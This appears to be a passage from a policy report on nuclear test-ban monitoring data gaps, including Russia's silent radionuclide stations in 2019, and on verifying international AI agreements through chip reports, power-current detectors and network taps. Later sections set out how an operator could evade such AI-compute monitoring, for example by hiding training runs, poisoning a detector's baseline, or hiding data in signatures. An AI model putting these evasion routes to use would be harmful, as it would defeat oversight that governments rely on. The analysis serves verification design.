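| Primary seismic | 98% | 97% | 5 minutes | 7 days | – |
| Auxiliary seismic | 98% (90% for certifying stations that already existed) | 97% | 5 minutes | 7 days | – |
| Hydroacoustic | 98% | 97% | 5 minutes | 7 days | – |
| Infrasound | 98% | 97% | – | 7 days | – |
| Radionuclide particles | 95% | – | 3 days | – | 7 days in a row, 15 days a year |
| Noble gases | 95%, as a goal | – | 2 days | – | 7 days in a row, 15 days a year |

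The percentages apply to a whole year. The experts warned that these figures would depend heavily on power failures, lightning and communications, and recommended stations that use little electricity and run on solar power where possible. According to Coyne and colleagues, the rules on timeliness stem partly from the timetable for on-site inspections and partly from security concerns.

Seismic and infrasound stations may store their seven days of data on site or at the national data centre. If the data centre stores them, the host's own computers may hold the only copy of any data that have not yet reached Vienna.

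A seismic array counts as working if at least 80% of its sensors work, and an infrasound station if three of its four do. A ten-sensor array can therefore lose two sensors and still count as working. Combining sensors reduces random noise roughly in proportion to the square root of their number, so the loss would make the array about 11% less sensitive, which could matter for detecting a very small explosion.

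### What the percentages allow

A station with 98% availability can lose 7.3 days of data a year. A timely availability of 97% allows nearly 11 days of data to be late or missing. For radionuclide stations, 95% availability allows just over 18 days of missing data, but the limit of 15 days' downtime is stricter, equivalent to 95.9%.

The table shows how different outages would affect a station that worked perfectly for the rest of the year.

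| What happens | Timely availability | Data availability |
|---|---|---|
| The link fails for three days and the station backfills everything | 99.2% | 100% |
| The link fails for ten days and the station can store only seven | 97.3% | 99.2% |
| The station has no power for three days | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| The host switches the station off for ten minutes during an explosion | 99.998% | 99.998% |

The ten-minute gap takes up only 0.002% of the year, but it is the only one in the table that hides an explosion. A host could switch off the station for ten minutes 1,051 times a year, or almost three times a day, and the station would still meet the 98% threshold. Even a 99.9% threshold would allow 52 such gaps a year.

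Shorter reporting periods make brief gaps slightly easier to notice. In its report on 2020, CTBTO (2022) said that member states were receiving weekly summaries of the network's health and data availability. But a ten-minute gap is only 0.1% of a week and still easy to overlook. To find a well-timed gap, a government needs to know when each gap began and ended.

A host can also degrade a station's data without creating a gap. The 1997 experts pointed out that somebody could raise the background at a site, for instance by running heavy machinery near a seismometer. The station would still send authentic data on time, but they would be of little use.

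### What the stations achieve

CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) gives the average data availability of certified stations in 2024. The last column converts the shortfall from 100% into days per station.

| Network | Required | Achieved in 2024 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 98% | 87.82% | 45 days |
| Auxiliary seismic | 98% (90% to certify existing stations) | 84.14% | 58 days |
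| Hydroacoustic | 98% | 84.52% | 57 days |
| Infrasound | 98% | 97.54% | 9 days |
| Radionuclide particles | 95% | 95.53% | 16 days |
| Noble gases | 95%, as a goal | 87.32% | 46 days |

The CTBTO describes these levels as high. That is fair for the infrasound and particle networks, but the primary seismic network, which matters most for detecting underground explosions, lost about six times as much data as its requirement allows.

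The averages do not show how the losses were spread across stations. At the 45 certified primary stations, a loss of 12.18% could mean that every station sent no data for about six weeks, or that five or six stations sent nothing all year while the others worked almost perfectly. Neighbouring stations might compensate for scattered losses, but losing several stations in one region would leave a gap in coverage. The averages also exclude the five primary stations the Commission has not certified. If those are counted as sending nothing, the network delivered about 79% of the data the treaty's designers planned for.

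Most gaps probably have innocent causes. According to CTBTO, the Commission and its partners maintained or gave technical support to more than 130 stations in 2025. The Commission made 18 urgent purchases for stations that had stopped working or were about to. A hydroacoustic station at Diego Garcia, in the Indian Ocean, has needed repairs to an undersea cable, which the Commission scheduled for 2026. Because there are only 11 hydroacoustic stations, a complete failure of one for a year lowers the hydroacoustic network's average by nine percentage points.

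Communications failures alone can use up the 3% of data that a waveform station is allowed to lose or send late. In 2025, the GCI was down an average of 3.4% of the time.

### When is a gap suspicious?

Frequent breakdowns make it easier to cheat, because one more gap looks normal. Suppose analysts suspect an explosion and find that data from the nearest primary station are missing for that time. If the station normally loses 2% of its data, the chance of an ordinary gap at that time is one in 50. At the average loss rate for 2024, it is about one in eight.

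Several silent stations are stronger evidence, provided that their failures are independent.

| Stations silent at a given moment | Probability if each loses 2% | Probability if each loses 12.2% |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2% | 12% |
| Two | 0.04% | 1.5% |
| Three | 0.0008% | 0.2% |

Stations often share infrastructure that can fail, such as a power grid, a satellite hub or a network run by the host state. If two stations in the same country stop sending data, a single innocent fault may therefore be the cause. A shared fault is less plausible if other equipment on the same link keeps working, or if the stations stop sending data on different days.

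When a gap starts can be more informative than the fact that it exists. A station that has been down for six weeks with a broken digitiser will have no data for any explosion in that period. But if a station has ten outages a year at random times, the probability that one starts in the hour before a particular explosion is only about one in 900.

However, analysts must be careful not to read too much into a gap that coincides with an event. At around 100 reported events a day, about half of all ten-minute gaps will coincide with an event somewhere in the world. A gap deserves attention only if the event was close enough, or large enough, for the affected station to have recorded it.

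The 1997 experts made this kind of comparison part of authentication. They wanted the IDC to check, for each event, whether every station with a high probability of detecting it had done so. They also wanted analysts to examine detections that no other station confirmed. The check can reveal missing data as well as false data, though again only if other stations have located the event.

Using several monitoring technologies makes it harder for a host country to hide an explosion by interrupting data. From an explosion near the surface, seismic waves might reach a station 1,000 kilometres away in about two minutes, whereas infrasound would take nearly an hour and radioactive particles might take days. The host would have to time several gaps correctly at the stations it controls, and it could do nothing about stations abroad. Coxhead and Jepsen add that one technology can cover for another.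 For example, hydroacoustic coverage of the Arctic and the Mediterranean is limited, but seismic stations can detect waves that pass from the sea into the land. The network has fewer chances to detect a well-contained underground explosion, which may produce little infrasound and release no detectable radioactivity.

### Data that arrive late

Backfilled data can support a host's explanation for an outage. If a satellite link fails, the sensor and digitiser should keep working, and the station should later be able to send an unbroken series of signed blocks covering the whole outage. If the series is complete except for the ten minutes around a suspected explosion, a failed link cannot explain the gap.

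Signatures stay valid however late a block of data arrives, so only the recipient's log shows a delay. A host can inspect the data on its own network before releasing them, and could therefore delay them routinely. If it always sent the complete data later, the delays would look harmless. They would also make it easier to explain a single day when the data never arrived because the storage disk had supposedly failed as well.

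An outage also gives a host time to fabricate replacement data, because nobody abroad has a copy of the original to compare. After an explosion, the host could use a false navigation signal to set the digitiser's clock back an hour, record an hour of quiet ground, and send that recording as backfill in place of the genuine one. Unless clock warnings revealed the change, the only trace would be a one-hour gap when the clock jumped forward again, and the host could choose an hour in which nothing happened. At a radionuclide station, an intruder who controlled the computer could enter false sampling dates.

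Data that arrive within five minutes are therefore more trustworthy than data that arrive after five days, even if both have valid signatures. A station could make late data more trustworthy by sending a signed hash of its recordings every hour over a separate route, such as a satellite telephone. With a DSA signature, this would take 72 bytes an hour, or less than two kilobytes a day. The data centre in Vienna could then compare the backfilled data with the hashes. A host country could still cut every route, but it would have to explain more failures.

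### Russia's silent stations in August 2019

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a military test site near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation. Webb (2019), in *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*, reports that Rosatom said the accident involved "isotopic power sources". Analysts at the Middlebury Institute concluded that Russia had been testing a cruise missile powered by a nuclear reactor. Others suggested a conventional rocket with a radioisotope generator, which produces electricity from the heat of radioactive decay.

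Radionuclide stations could have helped settle the question, because a reactor and a radioisotope generator release different isotopes. Russia had seven such stations operating. *Russian Nuclear Monitoring Stations Went Silent After Missile Blast* (Gordon, 2019) reported that the two nearest, Dubna and Kirov, stopped sending data two days after the explosion. By 13 August, only two of the seven were still transmitting, according to information Webb obtained.

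Lassina Zerbo, then head of the Commission, published a simulation of where the wind might have carried a radioactive plume. The table combines that simulation with the stations' outages.

| Station | Stopped sending | Plume in the simulation | Reported on 20 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubna | 10 August | Arrived on 10 August | No announcement that it had resumed |
| Kirov | 10 August | Arrived on 11 August | No announcement that it had resumed |
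| Zalesovo | 13 August | Reached the station | No announcement that it had resumed |
| Bilibino | 13 August | Outside the area of the map | Sending again and backfilling |
| Peleduy | By 13 August | – | Sending again and backfilling |

Russian officials told the Commission that the Dubna and Kirov stations had "communication and network issues", a spokeswoman said on 19 August. She was still waiting to hear when the stations would work again. The Fiji Times's version of a Reuters report noted that nobody had established what caused the outage or whether Russia had tampered with the stations.

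Zerbo avoided public accusations. On 18 August he wrote of "technical problems" at two stations and said that member states had access to all the data, according to The Moscow Times (2019). Two days later he announced that Peleduy and Bilibino were operating again and sending the missing data. TASS, the Russian state news agency, quoted him praising the "excellent cooperation and support" of the Russian operators.

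Reuters' *Kremlin says no cause for alarm after nuclear sensors go offline* (2019) reported that the Kremlin said there was nothing to worry about. Russia also told the International Atomic Energy Agency that radiation in the region was at its natural level, and that the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents did not apply because the site was not a facility for the peaceful use of nuclear energy.

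Outside experts were more suspicious. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association in Washington, thought Russia probably wanted to conceal details of the missile's propulsion system. Michael Schöppner, a scientist in Vienna who worked closely with the Commission, said in DW's *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* that the stations might have been shut down deliberately, because the ones that stopped sending data were those that air from the accident would reach.

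The pattern rules out unrelated failures as the explanation. If each of seven stations is silent 5% of the time and they fail independently, the probability that at least five are silent at once is about six in a million. A fault in something the stations shared is still possible, but it is less convincing because the outages began on at least two different days.

The match between the outages and the plume is weaker evidence than it first appears. A filter collects for a day and is left to decay for another day before the count, so air that Dubna sampled on 10 August would not have produced even an interim spectrum until about 12 August. A government that wanted only to withhold the result could have waited two more days before cutting the link. But a cautious official might have cut it without working out the timetable, or might have wanted to stop the sampling itself.

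The suspicious explanation also fits Bilibino badly, because the station is in the far east of Siberia and the simulated plume did not extend there. The official might again have been overcautious, but a technical fault would explain the missing data just as well.

A deliberate shutdown seems more likely than a series of faults, particularly since Russia had a military secret to protect, but the outages do not prove it. The data that Dubna and Kirov collected while they were not transmitting would be better evidence. If communications were the only problem, both stations should have continued to sample air and store signed spectra. A complete set from 10 August onwards would support Russia's explanation, and the Commission could ask for the filters and have laboratories measure them. Backfilled data from Bilibino and Peleduy are less useful because those stations were much further from the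 explosion.

In Dawn's *Global network's nuclear sensors went offline after mystery blast* (2019), Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute said that the network was too dense for one country to hide an event by withholding data. He was right about the explosion, since four of the network's stations detected an event that coincided with it, as Bellona reported. Isotopes are easier to hide, because a small release may be measurable only nearby and some isotopes decay within hours or days. Other evidence emerged later. A chronology by the University of Vienna (2019) cites fission isotopes, reported by 26 August, as an indication of a reactor accident.

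The case also shows how little the annual threshold constrains a host. By 19 August, Dubna and Kirov had sent no data for nine days, or 2.5% of the year, which is half of what a radionuclide station is allowed to lose. If those days counted as downtime, they would have exceeded the limit of seven days in a row. But if Russia later sent all the missing data, the stations would have lost none by the Commission's measure.

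### Is sending data voluntary?

On 20 August 2019 Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said that sending data from the stations was "strictly voluntary" for any country. He added that the Commission's mandate did not cover weapons development. According to Webb, Russia also accused the Commission of meddling by sharing information with the public.

Ryabkov had a strong case under the treaty's text, because the duties to share data begin only when the treaty enters into force. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* calls for "uninterrupted data" from the primary seismic stations. For radionuclides, the version reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists says that "each State Party" undertakes to cooperate in an exchange of data. Giovannini (2021), in *The CTBT at 25 and Beyond*, agrees that states provide raw data voluntarily while the system is provisional.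 She adds that they cannot yet use the treaty's procedures for consultation, clarification and inspection if the data arouse suspicion.

Ryabkov was also right that the treaty bans nuclear explosions, not missile engine accidents. The network inevitably records events unrelated to nuclear tests, and Russia had reason to object if data from its own stations gave more than 180 governments clues about a secret weapon.

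Kimball replied, in effect, that a host country must not choose which air others may measure. He said that protecting a missile's secrets was "not a legitimate reason" to cut off the data. This point matters more for verification, because a state that may switch off its stations whenever they might reveal something embarrassing but legal could use the same excuse before an illegal test. Without the missing data, other governments could not tell the two situations apart.

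States that provide data voluntarily still have some obligations. Under a general rule of international law, a state that has signed or ratified a treaty must not defeat its object and purpose before it enters into force. A few days without data from some stations would hardly do that, though permanently shutting down a country's stations might. Contracts impose more specific duties. By 2025 the Commission had contracts or similar arrangements to support the operation of 170 certified stations and noble gas systems. According to a conference poster by Han, the Commission expects station operators to meet the requirements for data availability, quality and surety, file reports and repair faults promptly. The Commission can press an operator to do this, but it would have little leverage if the operator's government had ordered the data stopped.

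If the test-ban treaty entered into force, countries would be required to send the data they now send voluntarily, and governments would have a formal way to demand an explanation for missing data. However, an explanation such as "network issues" would be no easier to disprove than it is now.

### After Russia withdrew its ratification

Russia revoked its ratification in 2023 but remained a signatory, so it could continue to host stations on the same provisional basis. Floyd said in *Statement from Dr Robert Floyd* that he looked forward to "continued close cooperation" with Russia.

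Practical work continued in February 2024, when the Commission invited bids to upgrade PS34, the primary seismic station at Norilsk in northern Siberia. CTBTO's *Design, Upgrade of Infrastructure and Support Services for IMS Primary Seismic Station* (2024) allowed only Russian companies to bid and made the winner responsible for getting permits and access from the station's operator. It also cited a facility agreement between Russia and the Commission that has been in force since December 2006.

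In 2025 the Norilsk project was still under way, as were projects to replace or renovate equipment at Peleduy and Bilibino, two of the stations that stopped sending data in 2019. The Commission also made an urgent purchase for another Russian radionuclide station, RN55, and held training in Dubna for the operators of Russia's waveform stations. This work suggests that Russia and the Commission still wanted the stations to work. It does not show that every station sent its data without interruption, and the projects can cause outages.

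Since late 2025, accusations of secret testing have made the voluntary arrangement more fragile. A government that believed others were misusing its data could stop sending data without breaking any duty in the Protocol. It could also do so selectively, by keeping its stations connected for most of the year and claiming a fault when the data mattered.

Some states have withheld data for much longer than a few days. According to the CTBTO, the Commission began receiving data from key stations in China only on 1 January 2014, more than 17 years after the UN adopted the treaty. Israel has complained that other Middle Eastern countries are making too little progress on their stations and that some existing stations provide no data, according to Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*. Unfinished stations do not lower the availability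 figures, because the averages include only certified stations.

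## What would carry over to reporting from AI chips and data centres

Under an agreement to limit advanced AI, governments would have to rely on reports from equipment on a rival's territory, a problem familiar from Simmons's work on test-ban monitoring. Most proposals for checking such an agreement focus on AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use by the thousand to train AI models and then run them for users (inference).

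The proposals mostly borrow from parts of nuclear arms control other than the test ban. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the IAEA's monitoring of nuclear facilities as a "vital role model". Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) found grounds for "qualified optimism" in the record of nuclear treaties. For each of three types of treaty, the strongest widely applied verification system had no known major failures, although weaker predecessors had failed. The comparisons with test-ban stations below do not come from either paper.

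### What an agreement might want reported

Governments would probably want to know where the chips are, how much computing they do and what kind of work it is.

A trusted computer could locate a chip by sending it a signal and timing the reply. The CAIS Action Fund, a US advocacy group that supports a bill called the Chip Security Act, puts the accuracy at about 50 miles and says the method would need only a software update. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that returns within a millisecond must come from within 150 kilometres. An owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but could not make it seem nearer. However, the method locates the chip's secret key rather than the chip itself, so somebody who had copied the key could answer from another computer.

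The amount of computing matters because some rules already depend on it. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on the developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. But developers report these figures themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical way to check them.

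Totals may not be enough, since a state could use an approved model for a forbidden purpose without doing any more computing. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), therefore calls for records that identify every run of a model.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the RAND research institute (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides the task into four checks.

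| What inspectors must establish | How a state might cheat | Main proposed checks |
|---|---|---|
| Declared work happened as described | Report training as inference | Records signed by the chips; re-running samples of the work |
| Declared work follows the rules | Openly run a model that lacks a required safety test | Testing the model on a secured computer |
| Declared data centres do nothing else | Train a second model and leave it out of the reports | Power meters; copies of network traffic |
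| There are no undeclared data centres | Put chips in a building nobody knows about | Tracking chips; inspections; intelligence |

A state that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest check, so even excellent evidence from declared data centres would be of little use if the state could easily build a hidden one.

### Where the reports would come from

The chips could produce some of the reports themselves. Secure boot, a security feature, lets a chip start only with system software that an authorised party has approved. Baker and colleagues suggest that this software could record the chip's work and sign a certificate stating, for example, which code and data produced a model. Yonadav Shavit's influential earlier proposal, from 2023, was that chips would log values during training and inspectors would later re-run parts of the training.

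*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip. The processor could check claims about how the chip is used and enforce rules, such as a limit on how much computing goes into one model. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers both new chips and ways to retrofit existing ones.

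Other proposals would monitor the chips from outside, without modifying them. Network taps would copy the data that pass between computers, and sensors would measure the electricity the chips use. These devices would work with existing chips, and governments could buy them from suppliers they trust. But inspectors would have to infer from these data what the chips were doing.

### How the safeguards compare

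An AI chip that signed its own records would protect them from the operator's other computers, as a digitiser's signature protects seismic data from the station computer. But unlike a digitiser, which does only one job, a chip runs any program the operator loads. The operator could disguise a forbidden model as harmless output, and the chip would sign an accurate record of a misleading program. Baker and colleagues list detecting such disguises as an open problem. A digitiser has the same weakness, because it would sign the data produced by a false voltage.

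Counting records could work better for chips than it does for the stations, where the digitiser does not sign the sequence numbers. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip keep a permanent count of its certificates. The chip would sign the count together with a random number sent by an inspector, so that nobody could reuse an old answer. If the count was 8,760 and the inspector had received 8,758 certificates, two would be missing. A test-ban digitiser could do the same. On an AI chip, the count would not include work done under unapproved software, so the hardware might also need a counter that advances while such software runs.

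Certification would be harder to transfer. The Commission certifies the stations' keys itself, probably with several people's approval, but the manufacturer of a commercial chip normally decides which system software to approve. In an agreement between the United States and China, one side would often have to trust a company under the other's jurisdiction. Inspectors could revoke the manufacturer's key and approve software themselves, but the manufacturer might still have built a hidden function into the chip. Inspectors could look for one by taking apart randomly chosen chips and comparing each layer with the design, but a modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and the manufacturer would have to disclose a closely guarded design.

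*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists alternatives, such as developing a design jointly or combining redundant designs. Cankaya wants to avoid any digital chip that both sides must trust by having processors from separate supply chains calculate the same hashes and compare the results. A forger would then have to corrupt all of the processors. Simmons's 1988 solution spread trust similarly.

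Signed commands would be much more powerful than they are at a monitoring station. Under some proposals, a chip would slow down or stop unless it regularly received a licence, a signed message confirming that its reports were in order. Whoever signed the licences could cripple a rival's AI industry by withholding them. Baker and colleagues discuss requiring several parties to approve such a step. They also suggest letting the monitored state's own computers issue the licences while inspectors watch, so that inspectors would have a record but could not block a licence.

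Licences would also discourage states from cutting off reports. Under the test ban, if a station stops sending data, the Commission can only ask why and offer to help repair it. If AI chips stopped reporting, their licences would run out, so a state would gain little by cutting the link. But an accidental communications failure could also make the licences run out. They would have to last long enough to cover ordinary faults, and a chip with a 30-day licence could do a month of unreported work.

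Physical protection raises similar questions for monitoring stations and data centres. Ansari argues that equipment should reveal tampering, as IAEA equipment does, because making tampering impossible is unrealistic. Data centres are in some ways easier to protect than a remote station because they have staff on site and usually security cameras. Cankaya wants inspectors to monitor who enters, which devices they touch and how the cables run, rather than rely on seals alone.

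These precautions are necessary because an operator would have constant physical access to the chips and, as Baker and colleagues found, researchers have repeatedly defeated the security features of commercial chips, some of them working alone on small budgets. Some flaws cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, whereas a seismic station would need only a new signing card.

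### A data centre that reports every hour

Suppose a state declares a data centre with 10,000 AI chips and says they only run a chatbot. Every hour, a sealed device sends inspectors a numbered, timestamped report that includes a random number the inspectors have just supplied. The report also gives the count of active chips, the electricity used, the amount of work the operator declares and a hash of the detailed log. The device signs the whole report. Even signatures that resist quantum computers would take up only 21 megabytes a year, about as much as they would for one seismic channel in a day.

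| What the operator does | What the reports show | What else might catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers the electricity figure after signing | An invalid signature | – |
| Deletes the report for 2 p.m. | A missing number | – |
| Sends yesterday's report again | The wrong time and random number | – |
| Runs a cable around the electricity meter | A valid signature on a false reading | Inspecting the cables; measuring the heat |
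| Describes training as inference | Nothing unusual | Re-running samples; sensors on the chips |
| Trains a model on 2,000 chips and does not declare it | More active chips than the declared work seems to need | Network taps; staff who report it |
| Moves 500 chips to another building | Fewer active chips, perhaps "under repair" | Checking serial numbers |
| Builds another data centre with untracked chips | Nothing | Satellites; intelligence; inspections |

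The hidden training on 2,000 chips is the most instructive case. Baker and colleagues describe a way to test whether declared work accounts for all of the chips' time:

chip-hours accounted for = *D* / (*P* × *u*)

*D* is the number of operations in the declared work, *P* is the most operations one chip could perform in an hour, and *u* is the share of that maximum an efficient operator would achieve. If *D* is 1.44 × 10²², *P* is 3.6 × 10¹⁸ and *u* is 50%, the declared work accounts for 8,000 chip-hours. If all 10,000 chips were active for the hour, 2,000 chip-hours are unexplained.

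The operator could reply that its engineers achieve only 40% efficiency, in which case the same work accounts for all 10,000 chip-hours. The excuse might be true, because efficiency ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and the equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could help honest operators become more efficient. That would make the excuse less plausible, but it would also mean giving technology to a rival.

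At 50% efficiency, 2,000 chips would perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold, in 116 days. A plausible disagreement about efficiency could therefore leave enough unexplained time to hide a training run.

An AI agreement should limit unreported chip-hours rather than the percentage of missing reports. A ten-minute gap in test-ban data can hide an explosion, but in ten minutes the whole data centre could perform only 0.03% of the operations needed to reach the threshold. If the agreement copied the test ban's 98% availability requirement, the 175 hours a year allowed without reports would be enough for about a third of a threshold-sized training run, or for three such runs at a data centre with 100,000 chips.

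This reasoning applies only to large training runs. Baker and colleagues focus on violations that take thousands of chips several months, but acknowledge that smaller uses of a powerful model might also be dangerous. A few hours on a few chips might be enough to misuse a model that already exists.

### A computation leaves no distant trace

Seismic stations in other countries can expose a false recording, but no instrument abroad can detect which model a data centre is training. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes the related point that traditional arms control relies on physical measurements that experts can check independently against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent that reveals harmful outcomes in advance.

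Measurements inside the data centre might partly replace the missing outside evidence. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a test in which a current probe attached to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip recorded 23.4 hours of activity. Software learned what permitted activity looked like, including idling, reading prompts and generating text, and flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways.

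In a continuous test, the software detected all 188 complete episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds. Detectors that learn from examples of training can do worse when training is disguised in unfamiliar ways. According to Kimpson, a detector by Rahman and Tajdari identified training with 98% accuracy but detected only 43% of one kind of disguised training.

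Kimpson's software also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could probably ignore most of them, because a large training run would set off hundreds or thousands of alarms at the same time. The chips resemble the sensors of a seismic array in this respect, but they all belong to the same operator, so they cannot replace a station in another country.

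The recordings of permitted work are a weak point, because the software may learn to accept training if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording. In one of Kimpson's tests, adding 18 periods of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold completely hid one kind of disguised training. The software raised no false alarms, so nothing seemed wrong.

Kimpson recommends testing the monitor with known training, much as the Commission tests a seismometer with a known signal. Such a test exposed one faulty monitor, which flagged only 0.17% of the known training. The test would not have exposed the monitor with the 18 added periods, which still detected ordinary training. The study used only one chip and a small model, and assumed that the operator could not touch the probe or adapt to the detector.

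Network taps could reveal much more about the work, but they would have to handle far more data. A tap on a connection that carries 100 gigabytes a second would receive as much data in less than half a second as the Commission's entire network carries in a day, so inspectors would have to record samples or hashes. The operator might also try to route data around the taps. Fibre-optic connections are fairly easy to tap with devices that split the light, but many of the shorter connections between chips use copper, which is much harder to tap.

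Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on a data centre's outside connections would cost less than 0.01% of its price, and taps on optical connections inside it 0.2% to 1.5%. Outside connections carry users' requests and the model's answers, so they reveal a good deal about inference. Training generates most of its traffic between the chips, where tapping is more difficult.

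### Evidence that inspectors may not read

Simmons's host wanted to read everything the equipment sent. The operator of a data centre wants inspectors to see very little of its data, because the records, unlike seismic recordings, might include a model worth billions, the code used to train it and users' private conversations.

Cankaya's answer is to commit to the evidence first and examine a small part of it later:

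1. A tap records the time of each message, hashes its contents and sends inspectors the signed hash.
2. The operator keeps the contents.
3. Inspectors later choose some of the hashes at random and ask for the corresponding contents.
4. The operator loads these into an isolated computer, which checks them against the hashes and re-runs the work.
5. The computer releases only the result the parties have agreed on, such as whether the work matched the declaration.

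Because the operator doesn't know which records the inspectors will choose, falsifying many of them is risky. If 1% are false, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. But the computer that re-runs the work must also detect the false record. Even an honest repetition can produce slightly different numbers, so inspectors have to allow some difference. Baker and colleagues think they could eliminate this variation for inference with little overhead, while training would require more tolerance.

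A dishonest operator might exploit the tolerance, or present records from different training runs as one. Inspectors could make this harder by requiring a verifiably random starting point and order of training data, but researchers have done only limited testing of such defences.

Operators also have to store the exact data that the tap hashed. If the hash covers a message's technical headers and the operator discards them, nobody can verify the hash later, even if the contents are intact.

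Under this system, most governments would see only the inspectorate's conclusion, as they do under nuclear safeguards. A government that distrusted the inspectorate would have no recordings to analyse.

The operator would also worry that the inspectors' devices could send hidden messages. Cankaya would give the operator a copy of everything a tap sends, so that it could recalculate the hashes and look for anything extra. But the operator could not recalculate the signatures without the private key, and a DSA signature can hide about 160 bits. At one signature a second, smuggling out a 1,000-gigabyte model would take almost 1,600 years, whereas a 256-bit encryption key would need only two signatures. So a signature method that leaves the device no random choices, or a way to check those choices, would matter more in a data centre than at a seismic station.

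### Data centres that nobody has declared

A nuclear test at a secret site still sends seismic waves through neighbouring countries, but a secret data centre produces no signed reports and nothing that a distant network could reliably detect. It uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat, which satellites may be able to see, but a state could put the chips underground or in a building that already uses a lot of power.

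Cankaya's design does not solve this problem. In an online discussion of the draft, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a reader objected that the system would need at least a trusted way to track chips. The reply accepted the point, called the problem "very important" and left it outside the scope of the design.

Baker and colleagues propose tracking chips from the factory to their destruction, with random inspections, cameras and identifiers that are hard to fake. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would gather AI chips in declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor their use or confirm that they were switched off. Both approaches would be easier for new chips than for those already shipped, which inspectors would have to find. Baker and colleagues cite one estimate that Nvidia shipped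 nearly four million data centre chips in 2023 alone.

People might be the best source of information about a hidden data centre. Baker and colleagues want inspectors to interview employees regularly in a building the operator does not control, so that the operator could not easily identify a whistleblower. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and building a data centre involves many more people. A state could reduce the risk of exposure by choosing loyal staff and telling each of them very little. If AI systems take over more of the engineering, the state would also need fewer people.

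*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), also from MIRI, warns that verification could become much harder if developers come to need less computing or learn to spread training across many sites. Several hundred small groups of chips would be harder to find than one enormous building. The test ban does not have a similar problem, because a state cannot spread a nuclear explosion across many sites.

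### What exists now

Many of the components exist, but nobody has combined them into a system that rival governments could rely on.

| Component | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' records | Billing data on customers, chips and hours | Independent checks; data centres that companies run for themselves |
| Counters on chips | Nvidia's H100 already counts operations and power use | Protection against an operator who changes the figures |
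| Signed statements by chips | Commercial products and a limited open-source version of workload certificates | Strong security; proof that no record is missing |
| Network taps | Parts already used in other industries, including stock trading | A full demonstration in an AI data centre |
| Current sensors | Successful tests such as Kimpson's | Tests on large data centres with a determined cheat |
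| Guarantee processors | Designs and research funding | Working prototypes and agreed manufacturers |

The UK's AI Security Institute has used some commercial chip security in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. They ran confidential safety tests that let the tester and the developer protect their information from each other. This is useful experience, but the participants were cooperating, whereas an international system would have to withstand a government working with its own chip makers and AI companies.

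*Open telemetry as a first metrological layer* proposes a more modest start, in which publicly funded computing centres would share measurements of power, temperature and clock speed for researchers to use in developing verification methods. Operators can forge these figures, a limitation stated in the paper. Unlike most AI proposals, though, this one would give many countries access to the same data, as the test ban's monitoring network does.

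Stronger mechanisms would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure controls on chips, and another four years for enough of the world's chips to include them, a total of five and a half to eight years. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips, in which case an agreement would need the cooperation of more manufacturers.
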